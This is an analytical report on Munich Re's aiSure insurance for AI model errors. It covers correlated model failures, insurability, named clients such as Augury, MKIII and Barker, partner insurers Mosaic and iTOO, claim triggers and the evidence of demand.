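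They first trained different types of model on the same data. With 16,512 California housing records for training and 4,128 for testing, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong among three types of model, including random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. For images, they used 2,000 training examples and 500 test examples from each collection. On one collection of everyday objects, two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, made similar errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. Language models fine-tuned on the same financial news showed more widespread correlations than the image models.

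Some of this correlation would appear even between models with nothing in common, because an unusually priced house causes similar errors in all of them. If these shared errors account for three quarters of each model's error variance, the correlation is 0.75 even when the remaining errors are independent.

Next, Li and colleagues trained eight XGBoost models on the housing data, leaving a different input out of each. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest among models that kept location and income but lacked a less important input, such as the age of the houses. Two vendors' models could therefore make much the same mistakes even if they were trained on somewhat different data.

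The last experiment bears most directly on generative AI. The researchers fine-tuned a range of foundation models on four image datasets and four text datasets, then compared average error rates. Foundation models that did well on one image task tended to do well on the others. The same was true for three text tasks on sentiment or emotion, but less so for sorting news by topic. Each correlation rests on few data points, since the study lists only eight foundation models for images and eight for text. The study also shows that some foundation models are better than others across tasks, not that two products built on one model would fail in the same month. The researchers had not optimized their models for accuracy, and they limited their conclusions to the models and data they tested.

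In an undated Munich Re interview, *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, Michael von Gablenz, head of the Insure AI team, said that the company uses its research in pricing, underwriting and controls on accumulation, but he gave no figures. The power to pause cover after a foundation model changes would be one such control, if Munich Re could use it on all the affected policies before losses occurred.

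### Which risks are insurable

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) wrote *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* for the Geneva Association, an international insurance industry body. They judged generative AI as a whole against nine standard criteria for insurability and found three main problems: the largest possible loss is too high, the average loss is large, and customers know more about their AI than insurers do. In their survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents were more interested in insurance. This suggests that an insurer that charged everyone the same price could attract the worst risks.

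aiSure's design deals with part of this. A limit in each contract caps the loss on that policy, and the technical examination reduces what the client knows and the insurer does not. But limits on individual policies do not prevent many of them from paying out together.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying on insurers' public claims instead of contracts. They found that aiSure was publicly described as covering 12 of the threats, fewer than several competitors. They rated hallucination and model drift as insurable, but the dependence of many companies on a few foundation models failed their tests of independent losses, limited maximum loss and affordable premiums. They found no public product that covered such losses across many insurers.

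Their rating of drift may be too favourable, because they treated losses from it as independent. The pandemic that upset Munich Re's card-fraud client could have upset other fraud models at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates the accumulation risk from AI as low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it, but expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on the same few model providers.

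### Premiums as "soft regulation"

Von Gablenz has also argued that premiums act as a "soft regulation" signal of model quality, according to Munich Re's summary of an interview with China Banking and Insurance News. A vendor with an unreliable model would pay more or fail to get cover, which would give it a reason to improve the model. Cyber insurance offers some precedent. Leung and colleagues cite research by Talesh on how cyber insurers became de facto regulators by setting standards for the companies they insured.

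Prices can have this effect only if a developer knows which improvements would lower its premium. Munich Re's formula is not public, so a developer that never applies learns very little about this, though an applicant may learn something from the examination.

The saving also has to exceed the cost of the testing. If better testing cost €50,000 a year and cut a €60,000 premium by a quarter, the vendor would save €15,000 but lose money overall. It might still do the testing if its customers insisted on a guarantee and it could not get one otherwise. An insurer may therefore influence vendors more by refusing cover than by offering small differences in price.

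The cost also has to reach the company that controls the model. The vendor of the airline chatbot can restrict the questions the chatbot takes and monitor its answers, but cannot retrain the foundation model. The vendor can change suppliers, and a foundation model company would notice if enough insured customers did so, but there seem to be far too few insurance buyers for that. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies.

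Finally, the insured losses have to match the harm. Fraugster's guarantee did not pay merchants for honest customers Fraugster turned away, so the premium gave the company no reason to turn away fewer. Harm above a policy's limit also costs the insurer nothing and has no effect on the price. Munich Re advertises "low coverage thresholds" on its FAQ page, which presumably means that policies begin to pay at fairly small losses. Premiums are most likely to be informative for such losses, because frequent small failures soon show an insurer whether it has charged the right price. Past claims might give no warning of a rare disaster involving a foundation model, and by the time one happened the insurer would have been charging too little for years.

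## Clients, partner insurers and evidence of demand, 2020 to 2026

Most of the clients Munich Re has named are young companies that sell AI to cautious buyers such as factories and lenders. For some, public documents show what the guarantee covers and who receives the payout, but they seldom give the exact performance threshold.

### Augury and missed machine failures

Augury sells software that diagnoses faults in industrial machines from vibration, temperature and other readings. A worn bearing changes how a pump vibrates, for example, and the software should warn the factory before the pump breaks. In June 2020, Augury announced a warranty called Guaranteed Diagnostics. If the software missed a fault and the machine then failed, the customer would receive compensation for repair or replacement. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB backed the warranty, which at first applied only to some types of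 equipment in new installations.

A single missed failure triggered a payout, as a single miss did in the 2018 description of Fraugster's guarantee. The announcement included no compensation for false alarms, so Augury, like Fraugster, had an incentive to be overcautious.

In December 2023, Augury and HSB extended the guarantee to lost production and to a wider range of pumps, motors, fans and compressors. Covering lost production can make a claim far larger: if a $5,000 pump stops a production line that earns $50,000 a day, a two-day stoppage costs 20 times as much as the pump. So the insurer needs to know how much each factory depends on each machine, as well as how often the software misses a fault. Augury gave all new customers the guarantee free for a year, so the number of customers who have it is weak evidence of how many would pay for it.

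Neither announcement mentions aiSure, but Michael Berger gave Augury as his example of an aiSure client in Dewey's *Insuring AI on the factory floor*, an undated Siemens podcast interview. Munich Re's AI team evidently counted the cover as aiSure, although Augury's customers knew it as a warranty backed by HSB.

### MKIII and the mortgage cover

MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, sells a loan-default prediction model to credit unions and small banks in the United States. According to a case study that Munich Re published in August 2025, the model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on over 5 million loan records. aiSure covers the losses MKIII incurs when the predictions are inaccurate, so any compensation reaches the lender through MKIII.

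In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that US mortgage lenders were insuring themselves against errors in AI credit screening, with MKIII as its main example. *AI makes mistakes?*, Lucas's summary of the story for the insurance trade, says the cover pays for "excess errors". These are defaults beyond the number the model predicted, if the model's own mistakes caused them. The cover excludes defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation.

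Separating the two is difficult. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans and 32 borrowers default during a recession. One way to divide the 12 extra defaults is to look at similar loans that lenders approved without the model. If defaults on those were 40% higher than expected, the recession would account for 8 of the 12 and the model for the other 4. Lucas does not describe how the insurers make this division. Munich Re says on its product page that MKIII's cover includes "shifts in borrower behavior", which a recession would also cause, so the contract's wording matters a great deal.

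Bryan Adler, MKIII's co-founder, told the Financial Times that "the main value is the capital relief". Lenders must hold capital, which is their own money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. If the requirement is 10% of loans, $10 million of capital supports $100 million of lending. If insurance lowers the requirement to 8%, the same capital supports $125 million. The profit on that extra lending could be worth more to a credit union than any claim it is likely to make.

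Lenders need capital most in a recession, but the cover excludes recession losses, so a regulator would have good reason to allow only modest capital relief. Adler said that lenders had been able to hold less capital, but Lucas does not say how much less.

In November 2025, Armilla AI (2025), a start-up that specialises in AI insurance, announced a warranty for MKIII in addition to Munich Re's cover. The warranty pays if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has verified. Greenlight Re, a reinsurer, provided some of the money behind it. MKIII said that lenders on its platform had paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover, enough to support hundreds of millions of dollars in home loans. At a premium of $3 million for $30 million of cover, for instance, the insurers would break even before expenses if they paid out in full one year in ten.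 MKIII did not say how much of the premium went to Munich Re.

In February 2026, MKIII began selling its model together with insurance from Instnt, which covers lenders against identity fraud. The two companies call the combination a "Zero Liability" growth engine (Mixides, 2026, *Munich Re and Swiss Re back Instnt and MKIII's new fully-indemnified lending*). Adler said that Instnt covered "the only gap in our coverage", which is hard to reconcile with the exclusions for interest rates and economic shocks. Munich Re has a stake in both parts of the package, because it also reinsures Instnt's policies alongside Swiss Re. When a borrower never makes a payment, the lender may not know whether the borrower was a fraudster or a bad credit risk, and Munich Re could owe money in either case.

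Other insurers are warier, and some have moved to exclude AI losses because they fear a wave of related claims that they cannot quantify. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that American insurers suffered heavy losses in 2008 on mortgage derivatives they had not been able to assess. The MKIII cover is much narrower, but losses could still accumulate if many lenders use the same model. Defaults can also take years to appear, while Munich Re writes its AI policies for one year. Michael von Gablenz told the Financial Times that Munich Re was comfortable with error rates "from very low to high" because the premium would reflect them. Pricing this way addresses the concern about inaccurate models, but not the risk of many lenders making the same mistake.

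### LiveEO and Barker

The European Union's deforestation rules will bar companies from selling products such as coffee and timber that come from recently deforested land. LiveEO's TradeAware service uses machine learning on high-resolution satellite images to check plots of land for importers, according to LiveEO's *Precision Analytics*. Munich Re says aiSure covers "eligible losses" from incorrect classifications, but does not say on its product page how accurate the service must be, which losses are eligible or who receives the money.

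The choice of eligible losses matters because the importer might face a fine if the model clears a deforested plot, or might drop a good supplier if it flags a clean one. The loss of a supplier is much harder to value. LiveEO gives December 2026 as the enforcement deadline, so Munich Re had no past penalties to use in setting a price.

Barker, spelled "Barkr" on Munich Re's current page, uses AI to value assets that lenders accept as collateral but struggle to price, such as art and private jets. Under its guarantee, if an asset sells for less than the model predicted, Barker covers the difference and Munich Re reimburses Barker.

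Suppose Barker values a painting at $1 million and a bank lends $700,000 against it. The borrower defaults and the painting sells for $600,000. The model's valuation was $400,000 too high, but the bank has lost only $100,000. Barker promises in its announcement to cover the "error gap", which would leave the bank $300,000 better off than if the borrower had repaid. The contract may well limit the payment to the bank's loss, but Barker does not mention such a limit there.

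In March 2026 Barker extended the warranty to loans made by USD.AI, a decentralised lending system, and secured on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re* (Musselwhite, 2026) quotes an executive at USD.AI's developer as saying that investors now have "100% coverage against loss given default". That can be true only if no loan is larger than the valuation. It also depends on whether the valuation forecasts the price at the time of sale or estimates today's price, because a later fall in the market would not make an estimate of today's price wrong. Faster chips can reduce the value of every older GPU at once, whereas a fall in the price of one painting has little effect on the price of a private jet. The extension therefore exposes Munich Re to more accumulation risk than Barker's original business did.

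### Other named clients

An asterisk marks companies that were missing from Munich Re's product page in November 2026. Augury was missing too.

| Use | Clients | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | FUGU, Instnt | Detects fraudulent orders or false identities |
| Cybersecurity | Deep Instinct, BforeAI, CloudCover* | Blocks malware, dangerous websites or other attacks |
| Energy and batteries | raicoon*, TWAICE* | Finds faults in solar plants; estimates battery health |
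| Farming | Growers Edge | Supports crop plans that come with a warranty |
| Earthquakes | SeismicAI | Gives early warning of tremors |
| Insurance | Qumata* | Estimates applicants' health from digital data |
| Legal compliance | Sustaind | Tracks changes in the law in over 120 countries |

Peter Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger in October 2025 that IT security was by far the largest source of business, followed by renewable energy. Security products suit Munich Re's pricing method because attacks are frequent and produce plenty of data. But one new type of attack could defeat several insured products at once, so Munich Re caps the total amount it insures across fraud models.

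The guarantees vary widely. Deep Instinct promised a low rate of false alarms and up to $3 million after a ransomware attack, according to Help Net Security's *Munich Re Group*. InsurTech Insights' *Munich Re partners with CloudCover* reports that CloudCover's ransomware warranty was worth $1 million. In June 2023, raicoon (2023) guaranteed that its software would find 100% of faults at solar plants and raise no false alarms. This is stricter than Augury's warranty because it covers both kinds of error. However, raicoon describes its software as detecting all "measurable" faults, and a narrow definition of that word would make the guarantee much easier to meet.

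Some of the listed products are not straightforward insurance of a model's performance. Munich Re reinsures Instnt's policies against fraud losses, and the harvest under a Growers Edge crop plan depends on the weather as well as the company's analysis.

### Selling through other companies

In May 2023, the insurance broker Superscript began offering aiSure to its clients (Superscript, 2023). A broker arranges cover but does not pay claims, so Munich Re still carried the risk. In 2026, Munich Re also began working with insurers that sell the cover themselves.

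The first was Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda. Since February 2026 it has offered AI vendors cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic finds the clients and writes the policies, while Munich Re contributes technical expertise and data, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Von Gablenz said the arrangement brought aiSure to "the reinsurance side", Munich Re's main business. The partnership also gives Munich Re access to Mosaic's international network of cyber underwriters, so its own small team does not have to find every customer.

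In March 2026 the insurer iTOO launched aiSure in South Africa. One of its examples is a fruit-sorting model that puts lower-grade produce into a top-grade export batch. An iTOO product manager told IT-Online that the cover is for AI that makes critical decisions on its own, and that professional indemnity insurance applies if a person still reviews the output. That distinction is less clear at MKIII, where one employee spends three hours a day reviewing borderline loan applications and the machine decides the rest.

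Justin Naylor, iTOO's managing director, said in Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* (2026) that an insurer might keep about 5% of the risk on a new product and pass the rest to reinsurers. iTOO would then pay 500,000 rand of a 10 million rand claim. This lets a company with no local claims history enter the market safely, but iTOO would also lose little by accepting a poor model. Its reinsurers would have to rely on their own testing or supervise iTOO's closely.

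### A measured trigger and an actual loss

Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, described the cover as indemnity-based but "parametric-like" (Souter, *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*). Indemnity insurance reimburses an actual loss. Parametric insurance pays a set amount based on the size of an event, not of the loss, according to a US regulators' definition quoted by Milliman. A parametric hurricane policy might pay a hotel €1 million when the wind passes 200 km/h, even if the building is undamaged.

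Mosaic combines the two in successive steps. The first is to check whether the model met its guarantee. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Bertram gave the examples of a model that values homes to within 10% of the sale price and one that catches at least 98% of fraud. If the data show a shortfall, nobody has to prove that the vendor was negligent. The second is to work out what the vendor owes its customer, which Mosaic reimburses.

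Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will catch 98% of fraudulent payments, and the model catches 9,700 of 10,000, or 97%. It has missed 300, which is 100 more than the guarantee allowed. If each payment was worth €100 and the vendor promised to cover the excess losses, the vendor owes the customer €10,000, which Mosaic pays. If the customer has already recovered half of that money and the guarantee covers only net losses, Mosaic pays €5,000.

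The guarantee itself can be for a fixed sum. TWAICE, which estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries, promised to pay customers eight times what they had paid for its analysis if an estimate was wrong by more than 2% (TWAICE, in a webinar announcement with Munich Re). A customer who paid €50 would receive €400, whether the error cost them nothing or €5,000. This works like parametric insurance for the customer, but it is still indemnity for Great Lakes, which insured the guarantee, because TWAICE owes the €400. Berger told Carrier Management (2022) that the policy was an aiSure policy.

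The measured trigger speeds up only the first step of a claim, and only when the outcome is easy to observe, although Munich Re and Mosaic present it as a way to settle claims quickly. Stolen card payments usually come to light within weeks, but a home valuation cannot be compared with a sale price until the home sells. Bertram also gave the example of a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, but a manufacturer can check that figure only if somebody inspects the products again or customers report the faults.

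### How much demand is there?

On its product and FAQ pages, Munich Re does not give the number of aiSure policies, its premium income or the claims it has paid, and it mentions no disputes over claims. There may have been none, or the parties may have settled them privately. Bärnreuther's remark about "several small losses" on a card-fraud model is the most specific public statement about claims. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product concept already had claims experience, but gave no figures. The only indication of premiums is MKIII's "millions of dollars", which includes money paid to other insurers.

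The product page named seven clients in a 2025 version and ten in the November 2026 version, which added MKIII, Instnt, LiveEO and Sustaind and dropped Qumata. This is weak evidence of demand, since Munich Re chooses whom to feature. Policies last one year, so a company on the page may no longer have cover. A company dropped from the page may also still be insured.

All ten clients sell AI products. The page lists no company that has bought own-damage cover for a model it uses, although Munich Re has advertised that cover for years. Bärnreuther also said that Munich Re was getting more business from vendors than from corporate users, so the list seems to reflect a real difference in sales. Corporate users may also be underrepresented because some prefer not to reveal that they worry about their own AI, whereas vendors buy the insurance partly to advertise it.

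He said his team still examined each case individually and was "not yet in a really production mode". He called AI a hot topic but did not know whether AI insurance was one yet. Because he sells the product, his doubts about the market are more credible than his more favourable claims.

Naylor described a similar situation in South Africa. More than 100 prospective clients had approached iTOO, but he did not expect to write hundreds of policies in the first year. When iTOO launched cyber insurance in 2015, it sold two or three policies a year at first, and cyber later became one of its largest lines. Making an enquiry takes little effort, so the number of policies sold after a year or two will be a better measure of demand.

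Munich Re claims that an insured guarantee "can significantly shorten sales cycles" because customers no longer need long trials. Bärnreuther said the guarantees had also increased sales at raicoon and TWAICE. Neither claim comes with sales figures. A fair test would compare how long similar customers took to buy with and without the guarantee. Comparing insured vendors with uninsured ones would not be enough, because Munich Re accepts only models that pass its examination, and better models might sell faster anyway. Bärnreuther also credited raicoon with raising energy output by 6% and cutting operating costs by 25%, but those gains would come from the software, not the insurance.

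Insurance also may not be able to replace a trial. A TWAICE customer deciding whether to buy a fleet of used electric buses could lose far more than eight times the price of the analysis if the estimate is wrong, so it would still want to test the software first.

The best outside evidence of demand is that other insurers have entered the market. Mosaic and Greenlight Re have put their own money at risk, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected no customers. Mosaic offers up to 15 million in cover but has not said how much customers have bought.
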